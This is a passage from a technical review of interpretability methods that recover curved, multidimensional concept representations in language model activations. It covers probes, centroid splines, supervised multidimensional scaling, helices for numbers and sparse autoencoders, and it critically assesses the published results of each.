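the inner product of the activation x and a probe vector Ψ(z) that depends on the concept value. For a fixed z, this is an ordinary linear probe without the constant b. For a fixed x, it is a function of z. The map Ψ sends every concept value to a point in activation space, so the probe vectors trace a curve for time and a loop for hue.

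The theorem by Yocum and colleagues about the geometry of this embedding follows in the same way as the earlier result for φ, by writing Ψ in terms of independent vectors v₁, …, v_r:

Ψ(z) = v₁g₁(z) + … + v_r g_r(z), so f(x, z) = (xᵀv₁) g₁(z) + … + (xᵀv_r) g_r(z).

The field is a combination of g₁, …, g_r for every activation. For example, suppose the probe vectors for an angle lie on a circle, Ψ(z) = (cos z, sin z). Every field is then a single wave with one peak and one trough opposite it. No activation can represent a belief divided between 0° and 180°, because that requires a function with two opposite peaks, such as cos 2z. Adding cos 2z and sin 2z as coordinates of Ψ allows some activations to represent such a belief.

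Yocum and colleagues applied linear field probing to fields over spaces of various topologies and found evidence that such fields emerge in transformers. In practice, a researcher fits Ψ(z) at a limited number of values of z and then has to show that these vectors belong to one smooth field.

### Nine means in Llama 3.2

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, proposed four checks for this. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long sequences of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number came close to that distribution. The concept is its mean, which the model has to infer because the prompt doesn't state it.

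The researchers kept the standard deviation at 100 and used nine means (300, 350, …, 700). At each layer, they trained a nine-way classifier on 80% of the activations. The classifier computes a score wᵢᵀx for each mean and converts the nine scores into probabilities. The researchers used its weight vectors w₁, …, w₉ as Ψ(300), …, Ψ(700).

| Check | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
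| Separability | classified held-out activations | accuracy of 0.87 at layer 0, rising to 0.99 at layer 15 |
| Continuity | computed cosine similarities between probe vectors | similarity changes smoothly with the mean |
| Interpolation | predicted Ψ(350) from Ψ(300) and Ψ(400) | the prediction resembles the trained vector |
| Local transfer | applied a classifier for 300 and 350 to other pairs of means | accuracy falls with distance |

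The high accuracy shows that the activations encode the mean, but not how precisely they encode it. The average of 100 such numbers has a standard error of 10, which is small enough to pick the right one of nine means 99% of the time. Means spaced 10 apart would be a harder test.

A single linear classifier can separate all the slices even if the manifold is straight. Suppose the activation is a single number t, with slices centred at −1, 0 and 1. The scores −t − ½, 0 and t − ½ classify all three correctly, because the middle score is the highest whenever t is between −½ and ½. A linear yes-or-no classifier for the middle slice would fail, because it can only cut the line in two. Sarfati and colleagues found that separate yes-or-no classifiers worked less well than the nine-way one. If such classifiers succeed for the inner slices, the manifold has to bend, so they are the more informative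 test of shape.

The interpolation check adds little to the continuity check. Sarfati and colleagues list several formulas for the vector halfway between Ψ(300) and Ψ(400), with both scaled to length 1. Linear interpolation takes their mean, and spherical interpolation takes a longer vector in the same direction. Kernel interpolation, which produced the published result, combines all the probe vectors with weights G⁻¹k, where G is the matrix of their cosine similarities and k is the mean of its rows for 300 and 400. But G⁻¹ turns a row of G into a weight of 1 for that vector and 0 for the others, so the result is again the mean of the two. All three formulas therefore give the same similarity to the trained Ψ(350),

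(s₁ + s₂)/√(2 + 2s₃),

where s₁ and s₂ are the similarities of Ψ(350) to Ψ(300) and Ψ(400), and s₃ is the similarity between those two. If these are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, for example, the result is 0.77. A researcher can work it out from the matrix used for the continuity check.

A replication, *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* (2026), confirmed all four properties qualitatively but found much lower interpolation similarities than the published ones, even with the original code. Trying different formulas didn't close the gap, as we would expect if most of them are equivalent.

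Sarfati and colleagues interpret the local transfer as a sign of curvature, but a straight representation could also fail this check. A classifier that separates 300 from 350 has its threshold near 325. It puts 400 and 450 on the same side, so it is right half of the time, even if all nine means lie on a line. A test for curvature should keep the classifier's direction and refit the threshold for each pair. Plots of the activations are better evidence for a bend in this study, because they show a curve as the mean varies. The researchers saw similar curves in other models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families.

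### The geometry of the probe vectors

The probe vectors have a shape of their own, which is related to that of the manifold. If the activations in every slice scatter around their centroid in a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix N, the ideal classifier has

Ψ(z) = N⁻¹φ(z),

up to a shift that all slices share. Multiplying by N⁻¹ stretches the manifold in directions with little noise and shrinks it in noisy ones. The probe vectors are thus readout directions, and a plot of them doesn't show where the activations lie.

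Sarfati and colleagues describe this readout geometry with the Gram matrix G, which here contains the cosine similarity of every pair of probe vectors. If its largest eigenvalues are λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and the corresponding unit eigenvectors are e₁, e₂, e₃, each mean μᵢ gets the coordinates

(√λ₁ e₁(μᵢ), √λ₂ e₂(μᵢ), √λ₃ e₃(μᵢ)).

The inner products of these points approximate the similarities in G as closely as three dimensions allow. The number of large eigenvalues indicates how many dimensions the readout needs. In Llama 3.2, this number grew through the layers, then dropped at the last one.

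This number depends partly on how the researcher trains the classifier. Sarfati and colleagues used AdamW, a standard optimiser for neural networks. When the *Belief manifolds* replication used L-BFGS, which gets closer to the minimum of the training loss, three dimensions accounted for a high share of G at every layer, and the drop at the last layer disappeared. Standardising the activations before training brought back part of the drop.

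Sarfati and colleagues left out the constants bᵢ, which can also add a dimension. In the example with slices at −1, 0 and 1, the constants are −½, 0 and −½. A classifier without constants can get the same scores only by using a direction in which all activations have the same value, say 1. Its probe vectors are then (−1, −½), (0, 0) and (1, −½), which lie on a parabola even though the activations lie on a straight line. So a curve of probe vectors is weak evidence for a curved manifold unless the classifier has constants.

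### Counting characters with 150 slices

In their study of line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues used both averages and classifiers. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and put them back at fixed widths of 15, 20, …, 150 characters. The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 formed the twisting curve in six dimensions described earlier. A 150-way classifier for the count, trained on activations after layer 1, had a root mean squared error of 5 characters, so each one-character slice was much narrower than the classifier's typical error. Narrow slices are still useful here because averaging many inputs can locate a slice's centroid far more precisely than the classifier can place a single input.

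Six principal components captured 82% of the variance among the 150 probe vectors, compared with 95% for the averages. The two figures come from different layers, but a lower share for the probes is plausible even at the same layer, because the factor N⁻¹ enlarges small bends in directions with little noise and estimation errors in the weights add variance.

Each probe responded most strongly to its own count, less to nearby counts, and then slightly more again further away. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing. They found the same pattern in the cosine similarities of the averages, and explain it as the result of fitting a curve into few dimensions. Suppose each point on a circle has a vector that resembles only those of its close neighbours. This takes many dimensions. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps only a constant and the waves with one and two cycles, and if these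 have equal weight, the similarity at an angular distance Δ is

(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ)/5.

The similarity falls from 1 at 0° to 0 at 72° and −0.25 at 108°, then rises to 0.2 at 180°. A faint second band in a similarity matrix is therefore not evidence that the network treats distant values as related.

The researchers also used probe vectors to examine the attention heads that compare the character count with the line width. A head multiplies activations by its query and key matrices before taking their dot product. The researchers did the same with the probe vectors, using the query matrix for character count and the key matrix for line width. Before this multiplication, the cosine similarity between the two sets was at most about 0.25 and was highest where count and width were equal. Afterwards, it was close to 1 where the count was slightly below the width. A random head in the same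 layer showed almost no such structure. Average activations would be a more natural choice than probe vectors, since heads multiply activations, but the choice may matter little here because the two kinds of vector show similar patterns.

Character count is related to line width in this dataset, which weakens the averages. A count of 148 occurs only in text wrapped at 150 characters, while a count of 10 occurs at every width. If every width covers the same amount of text, counts near 10 are at least 75 times as common as counts near 148, so the averages for the highest counts are much noisier. They may also be biased, since part of the curve reflects width instead of count if activations in the middle of a line also contain the line width. Computing the averages from text of a single width would show how large this effect is.

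### Centroids joined by a spline

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, turned average activations into continuous curves. They asked Llama 3.1 8B which day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They projected the activations at layer 28 onto 64 principal components, averaged them over all questions with the same answer, and fitted cubic splines through the averages. The spline for a cyclic concept, such as the weekdays, closes into a loop.

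The researchers built the curve for steering, but they also used it to measure distances. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities for the possible answers, and correlated distances along the second curve with two kinds of distance between activations.

| Concept | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
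| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The correlations along the curve are high partly because both curves pass through the values in the same order. If the steps between 26 values had random lengths between 0.5 and 1.5, chosen independently on the two curves, the distances along them would still have a correlation of about 0.98. The low correlations for straight-line distance are more informative, because both columns would be the same if the activation curves were straight.

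### Noise and the width of the slices

Averaging removes much of the noise in an activation, but the remaining noise adds up over thousands of dimensions. If the nuisance part has a total variance of V, the centroid of n inputs has an expected squared error of V/n. Suppose the curve for the release year has a variance of 1 and V is 100, so the year accounts for about 1% of the variance. Modell's training set, which is half of the works, would give 211 works per year and an expected squared error of 0.47 for each yearly centroid. If the curve is straight, neighbouring years are only 0.05 apart, but their estimated centroids would be about 0.98 apart, so a line joining the centroids would be about twenty times as long as the true curve.

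Projecting the centroids onto their first few principal components removes most of this noise, because the noise is spread over many directions. We can also correct the distances by splitting the data in half and computing every centroid separately in each half. For any two centroids, we take the vector from one to the other in each half. The dot product of these two vectors is an unbiased estimate of the true squared distance, because the errors in the two halves are independent.

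Fitting a few learned features to all the data gives less noisy estimates than averaging each slice separately. With n inputs split equally among K slices, the average squared error of the centroids is KV/n. Regressing the activations on d known features gives an error of dV/n, because the regression uses all the data to estimate only d vectors. For 70 yearly slices and five features, the error falls from 0.47 to 0.034. The advantage is smaller in practice, because learning the features adds some error and leaving out real ones distorts the curve.

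Wider slices also reduce noise, but they flatten bends in the curve. Suppose that as the year z increases, the curve moves steadily along one axis and swings along another as cos(2π(z − 1950)/20). The swing repeats every 20 years, with one extreme in 1950 and the other in 1960. Averaging over a slice of b years multiplies the swing's value at the centre of the slice by sin(πb/20)/(πb/20).

| Width of slice in years | Works per slice | Squared error of the centroid | Share of the swing that remains |
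|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 211 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 421 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1,054 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 2,107 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 4,215 | 0.02 | 0 |

If ten-year slices follow the calendar decades, the result is worse than the table suggests. The swing goes from one extreme in 1970 to the other in 1980, so it averages exactly zero over the 1970s and over every other decade. The seven centroids then lie on a straight line, and a researcher would report that the representation doesn't bend. Moving the boundaries by five years restores 64% of the swing. Any analysis by slices is therefore worth repeating with shifted boundaries and with slices half as wide.

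Slicing is a special case of the Manifold Probe. If each basis function is 1 in one slice and 0 in the others, there is no roughness penalty, and the researcher keeps all K − 1 features, then the fitted manifold consists of the K centroids minus the overall mean. Slicing treats the representation as constant within each slice and assumes nothing about how one slice relates to the next. The roughness penalty favours features that change gradually between neighbouring values, which reduces noise but makes the curve smooth by construction.

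This makes slices better for checking whether a representation is smooth. If the vectors for neighbouring slices are similar, the similarity comes from the activations, at least when the slices contain different inputs and other properties don't change along with the concept. Slices would also show a sudden jump at the start of a decade, which a penalised spline might blur.

### Surfaces and concepts without an order

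For a concept with two dimensions, the slices become cells of a grid, and a fine grid leaves few data points in each cell. A grid as fine as the splines' 40 by 80 knots would have 3,200 cells. Half of Modell's 17,381 places would then average fewer than three per cell, and the cells over the sea would be empty. Five-degree cells would contain about 145 places each, but they would span some 550 km from north to south and merge many neighbouring states. Splines with a roughness penalty avoid this trade-off by using information from nearby places where data are sparse.

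Measuring one curve per dimension and adding them up would take far less data, but the predictions did not match the measured centroids when Sarfati and colleagues tried this for the mean and standard deviation of their number sequences. They fitted one spline to the centroids for different means at a standard deviation of 100, and another to those for different standard deviations at a mean of 500. To predict the centroid for any other combination, they started from the centroid at (500, 100) and added the displacements along both curves. In the *Belief manifolds* replication, the predictions were close near the starting point and got worse towards the corners of the grid. The two parameters therefore can't be treated as separate concepts in superposition, and the curve for the mean has a different shape at other standard deviations.

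Concepts such as animals or countries have many values but no natural order, so there is no obvious curve to draw through their centroids. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* (2026) proposes to represent such a concept by an affine subspace, which is the set of all points

Lq + b,

where L is a matrix with k perpendicular columns of length 1, q is any list of k numbers, and b is a fixed offset. For k = 2, this is a plane that need not pass through the origin.

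Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, compared several ways of finding L. One applies principal component analysis to all activations for the concept. Others take the leading singular vectors of a classifier's weights, or of the differences between all pairs of class averages μᵢ. If the classes count equally, this last method is the same as principal component analysis of the averages, because

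Σ_{i<j} (μᵢ − μⱼ)(μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ = K Σᵢ (μᵢ − μ̄)(μᵢ − μ̄)ᵀ,

where K is the number of classes and μ̄ is the mean of their averages. It is therefore the calculation that gave Gurnee and colleagues their six-dimensional subspace.

An affine subspace contains the manifold but doesn't describe its shape. If the weekdays form a circle, the plane containing the circle also includes its centre, which doesn't correspond to any particular day.

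Appapogu and colleagues tested ten methods on six concepts and four models. They drew random points from each fitted representation, steered the model towards them and scored the text it produced. No method consistently beat prompting, but affine subspaces did better than single directions and subspaces through the origin, mainly because of the offset b and less because of the choice of L. Splines through centroids were competitive with the best methods, though the researchers could apply them only to ordered concepts such as days and years.

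The Manifold Probe doesn't determine the offset, b. For animals, L describes how one animal differs from another, while b includes whatever sets animals apart from other subjects. In these experiments, b was the average activation over examples of the concept, so it also contains everything else the examples have in common. Separating what is specific to animals from the rest of b requires comparable inputs that don't mention an animal.

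## Testing a shape stated in advance

Averages over slices trace a curve without assuming its shape, but researchers often already have a guess, for example that dates form a circle because the year repeats. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) introduced supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS), which compares such guesses by fitting several candidate shapes to the same activations and scoring each one.

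### Turning a shape into distances

The researcher describes a shape by a function d(z, z′), the distance that two concept values should have on it. For dates, z runs from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. If δ is the difference between two dates on this scale, the circular hypothesis is

d = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)),

the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1. The linear hypothesis is d = δ. A semicircle, d = 2 sin(πδ/2), bends but keeps the two ends of the year apart. The cluster hypothesis puts any two different values at a distance of 1.

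| Pair of dates | Circle | Line | Semicircle | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January and 2 April | 1.41 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 1 January and 2 July | 2 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 1 January and 31 December | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Only the proportions within a column matter, because the fit can rescale the activations. The circle and the line disagree most about the last pair, which is closest on the circle and farthest apart on the line. (The distance of exactly 0 is a small flaw in the scale. Dividing the day number by 365 would give 0.017.)

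Tiblias and colleagues also tested a line and a semicircle in log z, and a discrete ring on which distance is the number of steps between whole-number labels.

### From distances to a projection

SMDS looks for a matrix W that maps activations to a space of m dimensions, where their distances should match the hypothesis. The loss adds up the mismatch over all pairs of inputs:

Σ_{i<j} (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(zᵢ, zⱼ)²)².

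Minimising this directly is expensive, so Tiblias and colleagues approximate the solution in two steps. The first uses only the concept values. If D is the matrix of squared distances d(zᵢ, zⱼ)², and H is the matrix that subtracts the mean, they compute

B = −½ HDH

and its m largest eigenvalues. The eigenvectors, multiplied by the square roots of these eigenvalues, give each input a position yᵢ on the ideal shape. This is classical multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of distances into a map.

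The second step is a ridge regression of these positions on the activations. With the centred positions as the rows of Y and the centred activations as the rows of X,

W = YᵀX(XᵀX + αI)⁻¹,

where α = 0.1 in all their experiments.

For the circle, the positions are (cos 2πz, sin 2πz), up to a shift and a rotation. SMDS with a circular hypothesis is therefore the pair of linear probes for cosine and sine described earlier, and with a linear hypothesis it is an ordinary probe for z. The Manifold Probe learns its targets, whereas SMDS selects from a few sets of targets the researcher has specified.

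### What a stress value means

The score comes from held-out inputs. For every pair, SMDS compares the distance after projection with the distance under the hypothesis:

S = Σ_{i<j} (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − d(zᵢ, zⱼ))² / Σ_{i<j} d(zᵢ, zⱼ)².

This quantity, called stress (S), is 0 for a perfect fit and 1 if the projection sends every input to the same point. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher scores are better.

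In one experiment, the prompts contained a starting date and a duration, and the hypothesized shape was a flat sheet with these two quantities as coordinates. Llama-3.2-3B scored 2.17 with the correct labels and 0.47 with shuffled labels, which correspond to stresses of 0.11 and 0.63. The square roots of these stresses give the typical error in a distance as a fraction of the typical distance, about 34% with the correct labels and 79% with the shuffled ones. The difference had a p-value of 0.031 (1/32), the smallest that a one-sided test on five folds can give.

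Shuffled labels don't bring the score down to 0, because even unrelated points have some distance from each other. If r is the distance between two projected points and is unrelated to d, the lowest stress that any rescaling of the projection can reach is

1 − (E[r])² (E[d])² / (E[r²] E[d²]).

For a circle and normally distributed projections, this is 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36, which gives a score of 1.01. The next table gives this ceiling for four shapes, assuming evenly spread concept values. It also gives the scores Tiblias and colleagues found in three models after shuffling the labels.

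| Task | Shape | Ceiling without information | Scores with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | circle | 1.01 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Season | four clusters | 1.01 | 0.86–1.00 |
| Warm or cold month | two clusters | 0.38 | 0.21–0.38 |
| Frequency of an activity | logarithmic line | 0.55 | 0.24–0.52 |

A score of 1 is thus about chance level for a circle, but would be well above chance for a line. For the time of day, Qwen2.5-3B scored 1.04 with a circle at the end of the prompt and 0.98 after shuffling, which is almost no evidence of a circle there. But the researchers found a clear circle at the token where the time appears. They suggest that the two times in each prompt may interfere with each other later on.

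The same noise also raises the stress of some shapes more than others. Suppose the predictions have normally distributed errors and are scaled as least squares would scale them given enough data. If cosine and sine both have an R² of 0.8, the circle has a stress of about 0.10, while a line whose position has the same R² has a stress of about 0.17. The line's stress is higher because all its errors lie along the gap between two points, whereas some of the circle's errors are at right angles to the gap and barely change the distance. The line therefore scores about half a point lower, even though its position is predicted just as well. Reporting R² for each shape's coordinates alongside the stress would show this.

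### Which shapes won

The main experiments use five synthetic datasets about dates, durations, historical events, times of day, and how often something happens. A typical prompt describes three people who did the same thing on different dates, then ends with "The first person that took a bus was". The concept value is the correct person's date. Three variants keep the descriptions but ask for the person who fits a category, such as the only one who did it in spring.

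Tiblias and colleagues compared the seven shapes at every layer and at three token positions, mostly with m = 3. They used instruction-tuned and base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. For each model and task, they used at most 500 activations from correctly answered prompts. Each activation has more entries than there are inputs, so the scores on held-out inputs are essential.

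These are the best two shapes for Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the prompt:

| Task | Best shape | Score | Second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | circle | 2.21 | semicircle | 2.04 |
| Season of a date | clusters | 6.42 | semicircle | 6.29 |
| Duration | logarithmic line | 2.71 | logarithmic semicircle | 1.80 |
| Event of the 20th century | semicircle | 2.07 | logarithmic semicircle | 2.01 |
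| Time of day | circle | 1.25 | discrete ring | 1.18 |
| Part of the day | clusters | 6.54 | circle | 6.37 |

The best-fitting shapes were largely the same across model families and sizes. The shape changed from a circle to clusters when only the question changed and the descriptions in the prompt stayed the same, which suggests that the model converts the date into whatever form the question requires.

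In another experiment, Tiblias and colleagues named cities in the prompts and asked the models who lived closest to a given person. They compared a plane, a cylinder, a sphere and great-circle distances along the Earth's surface. The sphere scored highest in all three models. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, it scored 2.29, compared with 2.12 for great-circle distances.

The evidence for the logarithmic line is weaker than its large lead suggests. Tiblias and colleagues point out that their durations, which run from one day to four years, are spaced roughly logarithmically, so the result may come from the dataset. A model that represented only the unit might also produce much the same line, because a day, a week, a month and a year are far more evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale than on a linear one. The dataset contains pairs such as "24 months" and "2 years", which would help show whether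 the model represents length or only the unit. If it represents length, the members of a pair should lie close together.

### Rival shapes with similar scores

Most of the leads in the table are small. Almost any shape fits the seasons, because a linear map can send four tight groups of activations to any four points if their centroids span three dimensions. A line, a circle and the corners of a tetrahedron therefore all fit almost perfectly. Tiblias and colleagues make the same point about two groups, for which they advise using a simpler probe.

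The discrete ring scored much worse on seasons, at about 3, but only because its distances are impossible. It puts neighbouring seasons 1 apart and opposite seasons 2 apart, but a square with sides of 1 has a diagonal of 1.41. If the four seasons are equally common, even perfect activations give the ring a score of only 2.86. The great-circle hypothesis for cities has a similar problem. For cities spread evenly over the globe, classical scaling in three dimensions gives it the same positions as the sphere, up to size, and then compares straight-line distances between them with distances along the surface. Its worse score than the sphere's is therefore not evidence about the network.

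The best-scoring shape may also be only part of the representation. If the activations contained only a perfect circle of dates, spread evenly over the year, the linear hypothesis would have a stress of 0.26, or a score of 1.34. In Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 1.73 despite the noise. Either the activations represent more than a circle, as in the earlier example of a loop in four dimensions, or the dates are unevenly spread. The prompts ask for the earliest of three dates, so they could favour dates near the start of the year.

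To choose between close scores, Tiblias and colleagues repeated a ten-fold cross-validation five times and ranked the shapes in each round. They used a Friedman test to check whether the ranks differed more than expected by chance, then a Nemenyi test to compare pairs of shapes. For most tasks, they could not distinguish the top-ranked shape from those ranked second to fourth. They then drew 500 bootstrap samples by resampling the same activations with replacement. With these samples, they could distinguish the top-ranked shape from all the others in every task except the one about warm and cold months.

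The bootstrap result is less decisive than it sounds. In the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, the circle scored 1.862 for dates and the discrete ring 1.841. The standard error of the circle's average was 0.004 over 500 resamples, so the standard deviation of its individual scores was about 0.004 · √500 ≈ 0.09, four times the gap between the shapes. Both shapes were scored on the same resamples, so their order may still be consistent, but any consistent difference becomes significant in a rank test with enough resamples. The share of resamples in which each shape ranks first would be easier to interpret, because adding resamples doesn't inflate it.

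Resampling doesn't help if the right shape isn't on the list. Tiblias and colleagues accept this limitation. They present SMDS as a way to test candidate shapes, not to discover new ones, and argue that a broad enough list can still narrow down the possibilities. If no shape fits clearly better than the others, they recommend forming new hypotheses, and suggest that a model may use several equally valid geometries depending on the context. They also call for more discriminating metrics, larger datasets and interventions, such as their own experiment, which added noise to the fitted subspace.

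The list has since grown to include spirals, tori, cylinders and Klein bottles in UKP Lab's *Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, a software package for the method that also lets researchers supply their own coordinates. A longer list is less likely to miss the right shape, but it also contains more candidates that are hard to tell apart. For dates, looking only at the pairs that distinguish the candidates may be more useful. A circle and an arc with a small gap in winter differ mainly in the distance between December and January, which has little weight in an average over all pairs.

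### A helix for numbers

A researcher can also write the shape as a formula with unknown coefficients. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, did this for whole numbers in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They modelled the activation for a number a as C·B(a), where

B(a) = (a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T_k), sin(2πa/T_k)).

With one period T, the curve is an ordinary helix, which circles an axis while moving along it. With several periods, the representation moves around several circles at once as the number increases. The full model uses the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with period 2 tracks whether the number is even.

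The periods came partly from the data and partly from a guess. In GPT-J, the first principal component of the activations for 0 to 99 was roughly a linear function of the number, and a Fourier transform over the numbers 0 to 359 had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100 because it was strong in the data and fits a base-10 number system. They warn that the analysis is sensitive to the number of inputs, since the peak at 2 disappears with one more number. An odd number of inputs has no Fourier frequency with a period of exactly 2.

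To fit the helix, they reduced the activations to 100 principal components, regressed these on B(a), and mapped the coefficients back to the full activation space. This regression predicts activations from the shape, the reverse of SMDS, so the columns of C are encoding directions. With four periods, B(a) has nine functions, but sin(2πa/2) is zero for every whole number, which leaves eight nonzero functions.

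They judged the fit by how well it could replace the real activation. They ran the model on a problem such as a′ + b, replaced the activation for a′ with the fitted activation for a different number a, and measured how much the logit (the model's score for a possible next token) for a + b rose. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J. The helix, principal component and polynomial fits each have nine dimensions.

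| Task | Real activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix did better than the principal components on the first three tasks and worse on the other three. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use a helix for addition but may also represent numbers in other ways that the formula leaves out. Comparing a stated shape with a flexible baseline of the same size can thus show that the shape is incomplete, which comparing stated shapes with each other can't.

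The helix also passed two checks for overfitting. It still did better than the principal components when the researchers fitted it to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest. When they randomly shuffled which number went with which activation, the fitted helix no longer had an effect.

Later work supports periodic representations of numbers outside arithmetic prompts as well. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) compared several kinds of probe on numbers in ordinary text, using six models from three families. Probes based on sine waves recovered the numbers most accurately.

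Peaks in a Fourier transform are weaker evidence than such probes. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They also trained linear probes to predict a number's remainder after division by 10, scoring them from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect. A transformer scored 85, while an LSTM, an older kind of network, stayed at chance despite having a larger peak at 10. The LSTM's averages for the ten remainders differed, but the variation within each group was so large in the same directions that the groups overlapped. A Fourier transform can therefore suggest periods for a helix, but researchers still need to test whether a probe can read them.

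A shape that can be read from a model's activations may not be the one the model computes with. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B represents months on a circle at the token that names the month. But to find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, rather than moving halfway round the circle. At layer 18, where it combines the two inputs, the circles that fit have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and the researchers could not reliably find a circle of months at the final token until layers 22 to 25. When they moved part of the activation from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases.

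### A sphere for the night sky

Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested a surface, a sphere of radius 1, in their study of stars and constellations. They placed each of the 188 objects at its true position on the sphere and used linear regression to predict its three coordinates from the top 4 or 8 principal components. They chose the sphere in advance as the regression's target, as in SMDS, and didn't fit it to the data. The test is whether the regression correctly places objects it wasn't fitted to.

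In six of the seven models, which ranged from 32 to 235 billion parameters, it did so fairly well. At the best layers, R² reached 0.65 to 0.85, depending on the model, and the median error was 12° to 21°. Random guesses would be off by 90° on average, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°. The positions were much less readable in the seventh model, gpt-oss-120b.

A flat map can partly predict spherical coordinates, so a good prediction doesn't by itself rule one out. Astronomers record positions by declination and right ascension, the celestial equivalents of latitude and longitude, and a network might represent these two numbers along two straight axes. Declination is almost the same as one of the sphere's three coordinates, and right ascension is correlated with another, but the third would be missing. For objects spread evenly over the sky, even a noiseless flat map gives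 an average R² of only about 0.52 across the three coordinates, so the higher scores are already evidence against a flat map.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested the flat map more directly. They averaged the activations for each object over the prompts and computed the squared distance between every two objects. A squared distance is a sum of squared differences in each coordinate, so they could regress the measured distances on the squared differences in the coordinates of the sphere and of the flat map. Right ascension had a coefficient of zero or less, while the coordinates specific to the sphere had clearly positive coefficients. This test is stronger than ranking separate fits because a single regression includes the coordinates of both shapes.

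They also considered a map of the stars in three-dimensional space, on which more distant stars would lie further from the centre. Distance from the centre had no consistent relation to a star's distance from Earth and depended mainly on the type of object, with constellations further out than stars.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich believe they found the first curved manifold of more than one dimension that doesn't break down into one-dimensional parts, though Tiblias and colleagues' sphere for cities is an earlier candidate. It is unclear what the models use the sphere of stars for. When asked directly for coordinates, the models that can reason before answering located most stars and other objects to within 1°, far more precisely than the regression. These models included gpt-oss-120b, in which the sphere was barely readable.

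## Finding multidimensional features without labels

The methods described so far need inputs with known concept values, so they can only find manifolds for concepts that researchers have already thought of. To find others, researchers usually start with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained without labels to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then look for groups of directions that jointly represent one concept.

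### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE approximates each activation as

x ≈ a₁d₁ + … + a_m d_m + b.

The dictionary directions d₁, …, d_m and the offset b are the same for every input, while the coefficients aⱼ depend on the input and most are zero. In a standard SAE, aⱼ = max(0, eⱼᵀx + cⱼ), so no coefficient is negative. Training adjusts all these vectors and constants to make the squared error small. It keeps few coefficients active by adding a penalty or by keeping only the k largest.

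If the activations lie on a curve, an SAE tends to spend many directions on one concept. Suppose they lie on a circle of radius 1, the dictionary has m directions spaced evenly around it, and only the nearest one is active. The average squared error is then

½ − (m/4π) sin(2π/m),

which is 3% of the variance for ten directions and 0.8% for twenty. Two coordinates describe the circle completely, but both would have to be active for almost every input. A large dictionary can therefore represent the circle more sparsely by covering it with many directions.

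### Irreducible features

Two directions that are often active together may represent one two-dimensional concept or two separate ones. Engels, Michaud and colleagues define the difference statistically in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. A feature with several coordinates is reducible if some rotation and shift splits them into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active at the same time. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, while separate directions for breeds of dog would never be active together. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible, as with an angle on a circle. The angle's cosine and sine are uncorrelated but not independent, because a cosine of 1 forces the sine to be 0.

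The definition depends on the data as well as the network. A flat map splits into two independent coordinates if the places in the data fill a rectangle evenly, but not if they fill a disc.

Since real data never meet the conditions exactly, Engels and colleagues use two indices for a two-dimensional feature f. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between its two coordinates over all rotations, and it is 0 if they can be made independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line,

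max over v and c of P(|vᵀf + c| < ε√E[(vᵀf + c)²]),

with ε = 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. The next table works out both for some simple shapes.

| Shape | Separability index | Mixture index |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 0 | 0.08 |
| Points spread evenly around a circle | high | 0.22 |
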